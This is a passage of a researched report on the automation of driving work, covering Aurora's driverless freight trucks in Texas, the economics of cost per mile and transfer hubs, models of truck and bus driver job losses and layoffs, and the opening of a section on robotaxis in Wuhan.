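Mining in the Pilbara shows that automation can remove almost every driving job in an operation, with only a few controllers needed for every hundred drivers replaced. No robotaxi company has yet replaced drivers on that scale across a whole city's taxi trade. But every mine in this comparison had an owner who could decide who used the roads and what equipment their vehicles carried, whereas Waymo can't make every driver in Phoenix log on to its system or wait for permission to enter an intersection.

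Even among mines, some suit automation better than others. Evans reports that Li Binghao of the University of New South Wales expects fully driverless operations to become more common in open pits, but thinks underground mines will stay only partly automated for the foreseeable future. In China, extreme weather and damaged roads still cause problems for driverless trucks, according to 经济日报.

Driverless haulage could spread to other private sites where the same vehicles repeat the same trips. Mining Technology reports that Heidelberg Materials, a building-materials company, plans to put a driverless system in more than 100 trucks at its sites over three years. Ports and large freight yards also have fences and a single operator, although more outside vehicles may come and go.

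The savings may be harder to match outside remote mines. Each staffed truck needs about four drivers, whom a Pilbara company must fly in, house and feed. Avoiding this spending helps cover the high cost of installing a driverless system. Observers estimate that Rio has spent several billion dollars on automation in the Pilbara, including its trains and drills.

Mining is also a small part of professional driving. At four drivers per truck, the 5,684 trucks in GlobalData's worldwide count would account for about 23,000 jobs, roughly 1 percent of the number of heavy-truck driving jobs in the United States. Most of those American drivers work on public roads, where a freight company can choose its highway routes and build its own yards at either end but can't control the traffic.

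## Aurora's driverless freight trucks in the southern United States

Aurora Innovation, a Pittsburgh company, is trying to automate freight trucks on public highways. Its chief executive, Chris Urmson, was previously chief technology officer of Google's self-driving car project. In the spring of 2025, Aurora began hauling customers' freight along about 240 miles of Interstate 45 between Dallas and Houston with nobody driving.

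### An observer in the cab

A couple of weeks after the launch, Paccar, which makes the Kenworth and Peterbilt trucks, asked Aurora to put an observer in the cab. An observer isn't responsible for the driving, so the trucks still counted as driverless. Aurora said Paccar was concerned about prototype parts in the truck. It agreed to the request, but said the observer wasn't necessary for safety. In July 2026, Paccar's chief executive, Preston Feight, said the company still didn't plan to take drivers out of its automated trucks, according to Transport Topics' *Aurora advances third-generation hardware work* (2026).

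Aurora avoided the problem by buying trucks from another manufacturer, International, and hiring the engineering firm Roush to fit them with its sensors, computers and backup systems. *Aurora Rolls Out Next Generation of Driverless Trucks for Commercial Freight* (Lockridge, 2026) reported that these second-generation trucks went into service in July 2026 with no one behind the wheel, starting on the Dallas–Houston route.

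*The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026* (Paxton, 2026) reports that Aurora's trucks had driven about 440,000 driverless miles by the end of June. Nearly all of those miles must have been driven with an observer on board. They are still evidence of what the software can do, but a company doesn't save a wage if it pays someone to sit in the cab. The total is also small, equal to what four or five long-haul truckers drive in a year at roughly 100,000 miles each.

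| Date | Driverless miles so far |
|---|---|
| Early October 2025 | 100,000 |
| January 2026 | 250,000 |
| April 2026 | 370,000 |
| End of June 2026 | 440,000 |

Aurora's trucks covered fewer miles a month in the first half of 2026 than in the previous autumn. The company had ten driverless trucks in December but then cut the number so it could use some to test new routes, according to Aurora's *Fourth Quarter 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2026).

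The longest of these routes runs more than 1,000 miles from Fort Worth through El Paso to Phoenix. Lockridge counted ten driverless routes in July, but Aurora seems to count each direction separately, and to count Fort Worth–Phoenix as well as its two halves. If so, the ten routes cover about 1,650 miles of road, including the 400-mile highway from Dallas to Laredo on the Mexican border.

Aurora's *First Quarter 2026 Shareholder Letter* (2026) reports that the company's software had caused no collisions in 370,000 driverless miles. By the same rule that applies to Waymo's fatal crashes, this shows with 95 percent confidence only that the software causes fewer than one collision about every 123,000 miles. A trucker who caused collisions at that maximum rate would have one about every 15 months and would probably lose the job before long. Aurora also decides which collisions to attribute to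 its software. Its safety record is encouraging, but Waymo's covers about 600 times the distance.

### Aurora's targets and results

In October 2025, Aurora expected to have hundreds of trucks by the end of 2026, according to Transport Topics' *Aurora Prepares for Pivotal Launches as Losses Continue in Q3* (2025). Aurora's *Third Quarter 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2025) set out several nearer-term goals.

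| Aurora's plan in October 2025 | Result |
|---|---|
| 10 driverless trucks by the end of 2025 | 10 in December, then fewer |
| Extend driverless service to Phoenix with a software release in January 2026 | Aurora had approved the route by mid-February |
| Trucks without observers in the second quarter of 2026 | First ones about three weeks late |
| Hundreds of driverless trucks by the end of 2026 | 25 trucks operating in late July, only a handful of them the new Internationals |

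Aurora has mostly met its small targets, but its last one, 200 trucks by the end of December, is much larger. To reach it from 25 trucks in late July, Aurora would have to add about eight a week. FleetOwner's *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight* (2026) reported that Roush was aiming to produce trucks at a rate of 1,000 a year, or about 20 a week, by the end of 2026. That would be enough if production rose early in the autumn, but not if it rose only in December.

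In April the carrier Hirschbach Motor Lines signed a memorandum of understanding for Aurora's biggest order, 500 Aurora-equipped trucks that Hirschbach would own and operate, with deliveries starting in 2027. The two companies still had to agree on a contract. Volvo plans to build hundreds of trucks for Aurora's system in 2027 and to start running them driverless in the first quarter. Aurora's third-generation equipment, which it intends for tens of thousands of trucks, is due to go into production in the second half of that year.

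Aurora also wants to expand west. In August, Aurora and its competitor Kodiak received California's first permits to test automated trucks, days after the Teamsters union sued to repeal the rules, according to *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing* (Popa, 2026).

### What is harder for a truck

A loaded truck takes much longer to stop than a car. Federal brake standards give most new tractors 250 feet to stop from 60 miles per hour with a loaded trailer on a dry road, which is a deceleration of about 4.7 meters per second squared. A car can manage about 8. The formula for a mine truck's stopping distance, $d = vt + v^2/2a$, gives these results at 65 miles per hour (29 meters per second) if the software takes half a second to react:

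| | Dry road | Wet road, with half the braking |
|---|---|---|
| Car | 67 meters | 120 meters |
| Loaded truck | 104 meters | 194 meters |

The truck's sensors need to detect objects well beyond 194 meters, because braking as hard as possible is a last resort. Hard braking can make the trailer swing toward the cab or give the driver behind the truck no time to react. If a car has broken down in the truck's lane, it is better to change lanes early, because a 70-foot truck needs a long gap in the next lane. Aurora's new lidar has a range of 1,000 meters, twice that of the old one. Aurora says this gives the truck more than 34 seconds to react, which is how long it takes to cover that distance at 65 miles per hour. But the software may not be able to identify a distant object as soon as the lidar detects it, especially if the object is small and dark, such as a shredded tire.

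This lidar measures how far away an object is and how fast it is approaching. It sends out a continuous laser beam whose frequency changes in a known way, and calculates both values from the frequency of the reflection. The speed measurement helps the software distinguish a distant stopped truck from a slow one.

The trailer makes turning harder. Its wheels cut inside the path of the tractor, so the tractor has to swing wide. In a steady turn, if the point where the trailer attaches follows a circle of radius $R$, and the trailer's wheels are a distance $L$ behind it, those wheels follow a smaller circle of radius

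$$r = \sqrt{R^2 - L^2}.$$

With $R = 20$ meters and $L = 12$ meters, the wheels run 4 meters closer to the inside of the turn, which is more than the width of a lane. A truck also pulls a different trailer on almost every trip, so Aurora can't rely on sensors at the back of the trailer and has to check that its software can handle each type.

A truck also has fewer safe places to stop. A robotaxi with a fault can often pull into a parking space, but a truck needs a wide shoulder or an exit, and if it stops badly it can block several lanes. Before starting the El Paso route, Aurora had to show that its trucks could cope with dust storms, which can cut visibility within minutes. In a storm, the software slows the truck, and if dust blocks too much of the sensors' view, the truck pulls over or leaves the highway.

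Federal rules require a truck driver who stops on the shoulder to set up reflective triangles. A driverless truck can't do that, which Paxton describes as a major obstacle for Aurora. In October 2025 the US Department of Transportation let the company use flashing lights on the cab instead.

### What is easier for a truck

Interstate highways have no crosswalks, traffic lights or left turns across oncoming cars. A freight company can also choose a few roads and drive them repeatedly. Aurora approved driverless trips between Dallas and Laredo within six weeks of its first human-supervised runs on that route. The company says it can add routes quickly because stretches of interstate are much alike and its software now draws parts of its detailed maps automatically.

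Aurora's driverless trucks still have to coordinate with other road users, and they can't honk on their own. Fung (2026), in *The Most Polite Trucker in America Is a Driverless 18-Wheeler*, describes one truck letting several cars in from a ramp in heavy traffic and another changing lanes to make room for a truck on the shoulder.

Freight can also wait for better weather, though waiting costs money. In 2025 bad weather restricted Aurora's driverless operations in Texas about 40 percent of the time. Software released in early 2026 lets the trucks run in rain, fog and heavy wind, and that spring Aurora was working on letting them run in more severe rain. Aurora hasn't given a comparable figure for 2026, so it isn't clear how often weather still restricts the trucks.

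People find highways easier to drive on than city streets, but Paxton points out that an automated system has to avoid rare disasters, and a mistake at highway speed is far more likely to cause one.

### One load from shipper to receiver

The simplest way to use a driverless truck is to keep it on the highway and leave both ends of the trip to people. The trailer changes trucks at transfer hubs. A load from a warehouse in Fort Worth to a store's distribution center in Phoenix might travel like this:

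1. Warehouse workers fill the trailer. A local driver checks the paperwork, makes sure the load is secure, and drives to a hub near the highway.
2. At the hub, the driver lowers the trailer's front legs, disconnects its air hoses and electrical cable, and leaves, ideally with another trailer that has just come in.
3. A hub worker couples the trailer to a driverless tractor, reconnects the hoses and cable, and checks that the coupling has locked. Someone fills the tank, cleans the sensors, and inspects the tires, brakes and lights.
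4. The software drives to Phoenix, with remote assistance if it needs any.
5. If a tire bursts, the software pulls over and turns on the warning lights. A technician has to drive out to change the tire, which could take hours in west Texas.
6. At the Phoenix hub, a worker inspects the truck and uncouples the trailer.
7. Another local driver takes the trailer to the distribution center and backs it up to a dock, where the receiver's staff unload it.

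If each local trip is 20 miles, people drive only 40 of the 1,040 miles but still do nearly all the other work. Truckers currently do much of that work for no extra pay, but a hub has to hire somebody to do it by the hour.

Aurora is trying to automate more of this. In the spring of 2026 it began practicing weigh-station visits and refueling at truck stops, with a person supervising in the cab. It also wants to skip the hubs and drive directly between customers' buildings. By February 2026 it had begun supervised trips of this kind, including a route carrying berries between Dallas and Laredo, and it expected direct trips to bring in most of that year's revenue.

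Skipping the hubs would undercut the industry's main reassurance to drivers. Susan Adzick, president of McLane Restaurant, one of Aurora's customers, says its drivers "remain focused on the critical last mile." That is true as long as local drivers take over the trailers near the highway. If Aurora's trucks can reach the customer's yard, local drivers lose that trip too, though someone may still have to help at the dock.

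### Eleven hours at the wheel

The business case depends largely on the hours-of-service rules, which allow a trucker 11 hours of driving in a 14-hour shift, followed by 10 hours off. For a trip of $D$ miles at an average speed $v$, a lone driver needs

$$T = \frac{D}{v} + 10\left(\left\lceil \frac{D}{11v} \right\rceil - 1\right)$$

hours, where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number of shifts. The driver must also take a half-hour break after eight hours of driving. The table assumes an average of 60 miles per hour, and gives the driverless truck an hour in El Paso for fuel and inspection on the way to Phoenix.

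| Route | Miles | One human driver | Driverless truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas–Houston | 240 | 4 hours | 4 hours |
| Fort Worth–El Paso | 600 | 10.5 hours | 10 hours |
| Fort Worth–Phoenix | 1,000 | 27.2 hours | 17.7 hours |

The rules don't affect a single trip between Dallas and Houston. A driver can barely reach El Paso without an overnight stop. The drive would take 10.9 hours at an average of 55 miles per hour, about five minutes less than the limit, and a long wait at the warehouse could use up the 14-hour shift. A driver going to Phoenix has to stop overnight, and the driverless truck arrives nine and a half hours sooner.

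The advantage also adds up over a week. Truckers generally have to stop working after 70 hours in eight days. If they spend 80 percent of that time driving, they can cover about 2,900 miles a week. A driverless truck going back and forth between Fort Worth and Phoenix, with an hour's stop at each end, could cover about 9,000.

The trucks Aurora runs for the carrier Werner were averaging a little over 4,000 miles a week in the spring of 2026. That is more than a single driver can legally cover, but less than the 5,800 miles that two drivers taking turns in the same cab could. At 60 miles per hour, the trucks were moving only about 40 percent of the time. Bad weather, waiting for loads and the observers' shifts may all have reduced their mileage, so the newer trucks could do better. Aurora plans to run its trucks almost continuously but has not yet done so.

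Some trucks already run around the clock with human drivers working in shifts. Detmar Logistics wants Aurora's trucks to haul sand for oil and gas wells over a 60-mile route in west Texas for more than 20 hours a day. Each trip is short enough to fit within the 11-hour driving limit, so two drivers could share a truck and sleep at home. On this route, automation would mainly save the company from recruiting and paying those drivers.

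### Price per mile and the cost of a hub

Aurora plans to charge in two ways, according to CFi.CN's *Aurora二季巨亏2.7亿 自动驾驶卡车每英里定价曝光* (2026). It aims to charge more than $2 a mile when it supplies the truck, insures it and runs the service, and more than 85 cents a mile when the carrier owns the truck and pays only for the automated driving.

Human drivers may cost less than 85 cents a mile. The median heavy-truck driver earns $58,640 a year. If benefits and payroll taxes add 30 percent, and the driver covers 100,000 miles a year, the cost is 76 cents a mile. A carrier that paid Aurora 85 cents would therefore spend about 9 cents a mile more than it would on a human driver, and would have to make up the difference by running each truck more miles.

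Suppose that the truck costs $40,000 a year in payments and insurance, however far it goes. With a human driver that is 40 cents a mile. At 225,000 miles a year, Aurora's estimate from the Werner trucks, it falls to 18 cents. The carrier then saves

$$(76 + 40) - (85 + 18) = 13 \text{ cents a mile.}$$

This is compatible with Aurora's statement that carriers could make several times as much profit per truck, even if it looks small. If a carrier used to make a profit of 10 cents a mile over 100,000 miles a year, it made $10,000. At 23 cents a mile over 225,000 miles, it would make almost $52,000.

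Transfer hubs could cancel out the whole saving from automation. Each visit adds the cost of the yard, the workers who couple and inspect the trucks, the detour, and the local driver's time there. If a visit costs $H$ and automation saves $s$ per highway mile, a trip through two hubs saves money only when it is longer than $2H/s$. With a hypothetical cost of $75 a visit and a saving of 13 cents a mile, that is about 1,150 miles. Even the Fort Worth–Phoenix route would be slightly too short, and the Dallas–Houston route would need a saving of 63 cents a mile to break even. These figures leave out what customers might pay for faster delivery, but they show why Aurora wants long routes and direct access to customers' yards.

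It isn't yet clear from Aurora's accounts whether its prices will cover its costs. In the first quarter of 2026, it spent $6 million, excluding research, to provide services that brought in $1 million. In the second quarter, it had $2 million in revenue and lost $270 million. Aurora expects 200 trucks to bring in about $80 million a year, or $400,000 each. At $2 a mile, each truck would have to cover 200,000 miles a year, nearly as many as the Werner trucks.

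### Kodiak and Einride

Kodiak AI began on easier roads. Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak* (2026) reports that by the end of June 2026 the company had 35 trucks running with nobody in the cab in the Permian Basin, an oil region in Texas and New Mexico, which is more than Aurora's handful of trucks without observers. But Kodiak's trucks haul sand on industrial roads, where conditions are more like those in the Australian mines than on an interstate, so the two fleets don't compete directly yet.

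Kodiak wants to use much the same software on highways, and in September it still planned to start by the end of 2026. It keeps a list of claims it must support before it considers a driverless highway truck safe. At the end of August, it had enough evidence for 93 percent of them, up from 84 percent in February. At that pace, it would finish in the second half of January 2027, but it could take longer because the last few claims may be the hardest to support.

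The Swedish company Einride has an electric driverless truck with no cab. The company aims to begin highway operations in the first half of 2028 (De Lombaerde, 2026, *Einride eyes $250M in ’27 revenues, cash flow milestone the year after*). If Einride uses the cabless design on highways, it won't be able to put an observer on board as Aurora did.

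## How many truck and bus driving jobs could go: the main estimates

Aurora and Kodiak run only a few dozen driverless trucks, too few to visibly affect American trucking employment, so estimates of what a much larger fleet would do have to come from models. These estimates range from 11,000 layoffs in the worst year to 1.7 million jobs "threatened or substantially altered." They differ mostly because the models measure different things.

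### Which drivers are at risk

The biggest number comes from a 2016 White House report that counted 80 to 100 percent of heavy-truck driving jobs. Karen Levy (2021), in *RoboTruckers*, cites it but expects "a slope, not a cliff," because laws, public fear and truckers' other duties will slow automation down. (She is a sociologist who studies truckers, not the economist Frank Levy who wrote about the left turn.)

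In *Truck-Driving Jobs*, Gittleman and Monaco (2020) estimate that no more than about 400,000 jobs are at risk, and argue that predictions of millions of lost jobs are overstated. Popular counts of truck drivers often include the wrong occupations, and truckers do work besides driving that somebody will still have to do. Long-haul trucking is much easier to automate than local trucking, but it employs only a minority of drivers.

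They worked out the long-haul share from a 2002 federal survey of how far trucks usually travel. Waschik, Taylor and colleagues (2021) applied the same shares to 2017 job counts in *Macroeconomic Impacts of Automated Driving Systems in Long-Haul Trucking*, a study for the US Transportation Department, and treated trucks with a range of more than 200 miles as long-haul.

| Employer | Heavy-truck drivers | Long-haul share | Long-haul drivers |
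|---|---|---|---|
| Trucking companies | 880,710 | 51.5% | 453,773 |
| Companies that haul their own goods | 919,600 | 8.1% | 74,718 |

That makes about 528,000 long-haul drivers, or 29 percent of the total. The shares were already 15 years old in 2017, and the count leaves out the self-employed. In a 2010 survey at truck stops, 35 percent of experienced long-haul drivers were owner-operators, who own or lease their trucks. If that share is right, the count misses more than 250,000 people.

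The sociologist Steve Viscelli reached a lower figure in *Driverless?* (2018) by assuming that the buyers of self-driving trucks would be large carriers with long highway routes and few other tasks for the driver. No public data counted these carriers' long-haul drivers directly, so he estimated their number by dividing the carriers' revenue in each part of the industry by the revenue one driver typically brings in.

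| Type of freight | Revenue of large carriers | Revenue per driver | Jobs at risk | Average pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full loads, ordinary trailers | $30.5 billion | $174,000 | 175,000 | $46,641 |
| Full loads, refrigerated | $7.6 billion | $209,000 | 36,000 | $53,690 |
| Less-than-truckload (several customers' goods in one trailer) | $33.7 billion | $266,000 | 51,000 | $69,208 |
| Parcels | – | – | 32,000 | $59,660 |

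The total is 294,000 jobs. The 83,000 in the last two rows are among the best paid in trucking, and many are unionized.

Some of these figures are rough. The less-than-truckload carriers had about 127,000 drivers, and Viscelli assumed that 40 percent of them drove between terminals. Among the carriers he asked about, that share ranged from 20 to 45 percent, which would put 25,000 to 57,000 jobs at risk. He estimated parcel jobs by counting tractors, so he would have missed a second driver who used the same tractor on another shift.

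Viscelli's total is lower than the Transportation Department study's mainly because he left out small carriers, specialized freight and companies that haul their own goods. He thought small carriers would struggle to raise the money for driverless trucks. That matters less if Aurora supplies the truck and charges by the mile, as it plans to. Small carriers that don't automate could still lose freight to bigger rivals, and Viscelli expected some to cut wages or go out of business. His figure of 294,000 is therefore an estimate of the jobs most at risk, not an upper limit.

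### Counting hours instead of drivers

In 2022, researchers estimated how many long-haul trucking hours automation could affect. They used the federal government's 2017 Commodity Flow Survey, which sampled 5.9 million shipments, and kept the nearly 1.5 million that went more than 150 miles by truck. Using Google Maps, they split each trip into highway driving, at 50 miles per hour or more, and slower driving at either end. They assumed that software would drive the highway part and people would drive the rest, with transfer hubs in between. The table shows the share of hours that automation could affect as driverless trucks become able to run in more places and conditions.

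| Where and when driverless trucks can run | Share of long-haul hours exposed |
|---|---|
| Within and between southern states where companies were testing | 10% |
| Also everywhere else from April to September | over 50% |
| Also on all trips over 500 miles, all year | about 33 percentage points more |
| Everywhere, all year | 94% |

The range is wide because the estimates differ in where and in what weather the software can drive. It can handle highway driving in every row, but in the first row it works only in the Sun Belt. Aurora's routes in Texas, New Mexico and Arizona are roughly the beginning of that first 10 percent.

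These percentages don't convert directly into jobs. If trucks could drive themselves in Minnesota only from April to September, a carrier would still need its drivers for the rest of the year. It might turn permanent jobs into seasonal ones, or keep all its drivers and not automate. The hours also include the 10-hour rests that drivers must take on long trips, which makes the highway share slightly larger than it would be for driving time alone.

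With full deployment, people would keep about 6 of every 100 hours they work now. If cheaper trucking increased the amount of freight by half, new local work would raise that to 9 hours. Freight would have to grow to nearly 17 times its current amount to restore all 100.

Viscelli nevertheless thinks that new local jobs could outnumber the long-haul jobs lost. He includes delivery jobs created by the growth of online shopping, which would happen whether or not trucks drive themselves on the highway. He also expects the hubs to create more than 100,000 jobs. Both views could be right about the total number of driving jobs, but growth in parcel delivery wouldn't show that automation had created jobs to replace those it eliminated.

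The 94 percent figure is also based on the assumption that truckers won't be needed on board for their other duties. Levy's examples include checking the temperature of refrigerated goods and making repairs. But the five truckers the 2022 researchers interviewed did few repairs. Some fixed small things such as a broken headlight, and they called for help with anything serious. None saw a major barrier to driverless trucks on highways, though some mentioned bad weather and missing lane markings. Five people are too few to represent the whole occupation, but their answers fit Gittleman and Monaco's view that long-haul work is the easiest to automate.

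### How jobs can disappear without layoffs

Waschik and colleagues found that automation would cause at most about 11,000 layoffs of long-haul drivers in any year. The number of jobs lost could be higher, because employers lay drivers off only when they need to cut jobs faster than drivers leave on their own.

Suppose there are $N$ drivers. Each year, software takes over a share $a$ of the work they now do, demand for freight grows by $g$, and a share $q$ of drivers leave the occupation. Layoffs are then about

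$$N \times \max(0,\; a - g - q).$$

The study starts with about 559,000 long-haul drivers, annual growth of 1.8 percent and 10.5 percent of drivers leaving each year. Layoffs begin only when automation takes more than 12.3 percent of the drivers' remaining work in a year, which is the sum of those two rates. The table compares two speeds of adoption and shows what happens if growth stops or fewer drivers leave.

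| Growth and exits | Layoffs if $a$ is 8% | Layoffs if $a$ is 15% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8% growth, 10.5% leave | 0 | 15,100 |
| No growth, 10.5% leave | 0 | 25,200 |
| 1.8% growth, 5% leave | 6,700 | 45,800 |
| No growth, 5% leave | 16,800 | 55,900 |

Automation can proceed at a steady pace and still start to cause layoffs, because fewer human drivers are left each year. If software takes over a share $c$ of all long-haul work in a year, and has already taken a share $F$, then

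$$a = \frac{c}{1-F}.$$

With $c$ at 8 percent, $a$ starts at 8 percent and passes 12.3 percent once about 35 percent of the work is automated.

Waschik and colleagues modeled three speeds of adoption. Ten years after driverless trucks become available, they make up 19 percent of new long-haul trucks in the slow scenario, 48 percent in the medium one and 75 percent in the fast one. Layoffs occur only in the fast scenario, which the researchers call very optimistic. They begin after the ninth year, when about half the fleet is driverless, and last for five years. Many drivers have already left by then, so 11,000 layoffs is around 3 percent of the remaining drivers.

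The number of jobs falls much further. The study assumes that about 19 percent of long-haul work will always need a person on board, for example to guard valuable goods or carry hazardous ones. Its hiring figures for the thirtieth year imply about 900,000 long-haul drivers without automation but fewer than 200,000 in the fast scenario, which is more than 350,000 below the starting number. Most of the lost jobs would disappear when drivers retired or changed occupation and nobody replaced them.

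The fast scenario would require carriers to buy roughly 60,000 driverless trucks in the tenth year. Aurora's target was 200 in total by the end of 2026. If we count 2025, when Aurora began driverless deliveries, as the first year, the layoffs would begin around 2034.

### How reliable the layoff estimate is

The result depends heavily on the exit rate. When Waschik and colleagues halved the growth rate of freight, peak layoffs rose only from about 11,300 to 12,300. But they kept the exit rate at 10.5 percent throughout.

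Exits, which count only drivers who retire, die or take up other work, are much lower than turnover. Annual turnover at large carriers of full loads was 95 percent in late 2017, but many of those drivers had only moved to another carrier. Such a move opens a vacancy at one company and fills one at another, so the number of people who need a driving job stays the same. If we used turnover as $q$ in the formula, we would wrongly conclude that no speed of automation could ever cause a layoff.

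Even the true exit rate might not stay at 10.5 percent, because new drivers leave far more often than experienced ones. Viscelli cites a study of more than 5,000 people hired by one large carrier, 90 percent of them inexperienced. Half left the company within about six months.

Suppose a fifth of all drivers are newcomers, and each year 40 percent of newcomers and 3 percent of other drivers leave the occupation. The overall exit rate is then 10.4 percent. If carriers respond to automation by hiring no more newcomers, that rate gradually falls toward 3 percent, and even an $a$ of 8 percent would then cause layoffs. Retirement would help in some parts of the industry, since the median less-than-truckload driver was 49 and the median driver in a company's own fleet was 57, but retirements wouldn't happen evenly or on schedule.

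The study also assumes, in effect, that one driverless truck replaces one driver. New trucks replace about a ninth of the long-haul fleet each year, so automation could take at most 11 percent of the work in its first year, which is below the threshold for layoffs. But the trucks Aurora runs for Werner cover about twice as many miles as a typical human-driven truck. If every new truck did that, and carriers parked the older trucks they no longer needed, automation could take 22 percent of the work in a year. By the same formula, that would mean about 55,000 immediate layoffs.

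Waschik and colleagues conclude that laid-off drivers should be able to find local trucking jobs, because about 133,500 local drivers leave the occupation each year. But the laid-off drivers would have to compete for those openings with the people who fill them now and with everyone who would otherwise have gone into long-haul trucking.

The study's other well-known result is that automation would raise total US employment by an average of 26,400 jobs in the slow scenario and 35,100 in the fast one. These are average differences from a future without automation, not new jobs added every year. They come from a model of the whole economy, which works roughly like this:

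1. Driverless trucks make freight cheaper and lead companies to invest more.
2. With more equipment, the average worker produces more, so employers want to hire more people.
3. The model takes the supply of workers from population and participation in the labor force, which automation doesn't change. Employers therefore bid up wages.
4. Higher wages bring employment back toward where it would have been.

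The model treats all workers as part of a single labor market, so it can't show whether a 55-year-old trucker in rural Arkansas could do any of the new jobs. Its assumptions also practically rule out lasting unemployment. Its results are reasonable evidence that cheaper freight would benefit the economy, but weak evidence about what would happen to truckers.

In a 2025 presentation, *Macroeconomic Impacts of Automated Long-Haul Trucking*, one of the study's contributors acknowledged that the study described the technology and the industry as they had been five or six years earlier. The contributor also noted that driverless trucks had since gone into service and that freight had been in a long recession. In a recession, $g$ can be negative, and drivers may be less willing to quit because they have fewer jobs to go to.

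### City buses

In a January 2021 report to Congress, the Transportation Department also examined transit buses. About 158,800 Americans drive buses other than school buses. City drivers spend most of their shifts driving, so a large share of their hours is exposed to automation. But passengers may need help at any stop, so workers at the ends of the route couldn't take over all the non-driving work, as they could in trucking.

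Federal disability rules require transit staff to help passengers who need it with ramps and wheelchair restraints. An agency could try to automate the equipment, send somebody to meet the bus, or keep an attendant on board. Only the first two would save most of a driver's wage. If agencies keep attendants, city buses could end up like school buses, with lower pay but about as many workers.

The layoff formula also applies to bus drivers. About one in seven leaves each year, and a large city bus usually lasts at least 12 years. If every new bus were driverless, automation would take over about 8 percent of the work each year. With no growth in service, layoffs would start only when about two-fifths of the buses were driverless. That may be too optimistic, because the one-in-seven figure mostly reflects school bus drivers, and city drivers, who have better pay and pensions, probably leave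 less often. If only 7 percent left each year, layoffs could start at once.

City bus drivers also have more legal protection than truckers. Transit agencies that take federal grants have to protect their employees from being made worse off as a result of the grants. That doesn't prevent an agency from leaving jobs vacant when drivers retire.

### Whether there is a shortage of drivers

Companies that develop driverless trucks often say the trucks will fill jobs that nobody wants. The American Trucking Associations, which represents carriers, has forecast a shortage of tens of thousands of drivers almost continually since at least 2005. It put the shortage at 50,000 in 2017.

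Viscelli argues that the real problem is low pay and bad conditions. The association's figures depend on how many drivers employers say they would hire, presumably at something like current pay. More than 10 million Americans hold a commercial driver's license, but only about 3 million trucks require one. Some license holders drive buses or do other work that requires one, but Viscelli thinks several million have tried long-haul trucking and left. Drivers may be away for weeks at a time, and many work the equivalent of two full-time jobs.

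Turnover supports his explanation. It was 95 percent at large carriers of full loads, but only 7 percent at less-than-truckload carriers and 8 percent in companies' own fleets, where pay is better. If too few people were willing to drive trucks, all of these employers should have trouble keeping drivers. But the comparison doesn't separate the effect of pay from that of sleeping at home more often.

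Burks and Monaco (2018) found in *Is the U.S. Labor Market for Truck Drivers Broken?* that the market for truck drivers as a whole works about as well as the markets for other blue-collar jobs. When pay rises, people move into trucking from other occupations, so a shortage shouldn't last for decades.

A carrier can still struggle to find drivers. Viscelli describes the market for full loads as so competitive that a carrier quickly loses customers if it raises its prices to pay drivers more. Many carriers therefore recruit beginners, put them in debt for their training, and replace them when they leave, which probably does look like a shortage from inside the company.

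The dispute matters for automation because driverless trucks would displace nobody if they only filled vacancies. But even if the 50,000 vacancies were real, they would equal only about a sixth of Viscelli's 294,000 jobs. And if the vacancies exist because pay is too low, driverless trucks would relieve carriers of the pressure to raise it.

### What the remaining trucking jobs would be like

If driverless trucks take over long-haul freight between hubs, many of the remaining drivers will move trailers between a hub and a warehouse. Viscelli expects this work to resemble hauling containers from seaports, which is some of the worst-paid trucking in the country. The more than 2,000 port drivers surveyed worked an average of 59 hours a week. Employees earned about $35,000 a year and independent contractors $28,783. At 59 hours a week all year, a contractor would make about $9.40 an hour before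 taxes.

More than 80 percent of port drivers were contractors, and Viscelli reports that most of them should legally have been employees. A company that pays by the load has little reason to prevent delays, because the driver bears the cost of waiting. Local haulage is also cheap to enter, since an old truck is good enough for short trips. Apps that match drivers with loads could push rates down further.

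Some local trucking jobs are better than this. By Viscelli's figures, local drivers at less-than-truckload carriers earned about $57,000 to $61,000, which was only about $10,000 less than colleagues who drove between terminals. They had steady employers and often a union. A highway driver who moved to such a job would take a modest pay cut and sleep at home. A driver who moved from a good less-than-truckload job to port-style contracting would lose more than half of their income.

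Other arrangements would keep a driver with the truck. In one, a person drives the first truck in a line and driverless trucks follow close behind. Viscelli thinks this is technically easier than sending trucks out alone and could combine cheaper freight with better long-haul jobs. But if one driver leads two driverless trucks, two of every three highway driving jobs would still disappear.

In another scenario, the trucker sleeps in the cab while the software drives, which could leave the trucker exhausted. In Viscelli's example of a 500-mile load, the driver spends several hours picking up the load, tries to sleep for about nine hours in a moving truck, then wakes up to drive through the city, unload and collect the next load. Today's driver trainers keep a similar schedule when they share a truck with a beginner, and they often work more than 100 hours a week and become extremely tired.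 Truckers who are paid by the mile would have a strong incentive to work too much if the truck never had to stop.

A trucker could also work from an office near home, steering the truck remotely through city streets. Viscelli considered this the least likely arrangement because it needs reliable connections and expensive equipment. Remote driving might attract people who won't live on the road, but the larger supply of drivers could lower pay.

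In *Autonomous Trucking*, D'Agostino and Fuller (2026) reviewed earlier research and interviewed experts for the University of California, Davis. They concluded that partial automation, which assists drivers, is likely to spread faster than driverless trucks. They also expect people to keep working with automated trucks in every form they studied, by preparing them for trips, riding in them or helping remotely. They don't estimate how many of these jobs there would be, and they say regulation will affect how good the jobs are.

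Partial automation could make driving safer and less tiring, but Karen Levy points out that employers already use electronic systems to monitor and manage truckers much more closely than they once did, in a job that had offered unusual independence. She describes AI as a double threat to truckers because it may replace some of them and gives employers more control over those who stay.

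## Resistance by drivers and governments: Wuhan and California

How many drivers lose work in a given year depends on how fast driverless vehicles spread, and governments can slow that spread. Drivers in the central Chinese city of Wuhan and in California have asked their governments to do so. Wuhan's taxi drivers got no visible result, though a technical failure later took the robotaxis off the city's roads for four months. California kept heavy driverless trucks off its roads for about a decade, and the truckers' union is now in court over the state's decision to allow them.

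### Cheap rides in Wuhan

Baidu launched the Apollo Go service in 2021 and made Wuhan its main driverless market. The service area there grew to 3,000 square kilometers, more than three times the size of Waymo's largest, and each car gave about 20 rides on a busy day, according to 金融科技日报 (FintecDaily), a Chinese financial technology site.

In the summer of 2024 Apollo Go had just over 400 cars in Wuhan. Chinese press reports put the fare for a ten-kilometer ride at 4 to 16 yuan, compared with 18 to 30 yuan for a car with a human driver. Baidu was subsidizing the rides, so the lower fares didn't mean that robotaxis were cheaper to run.

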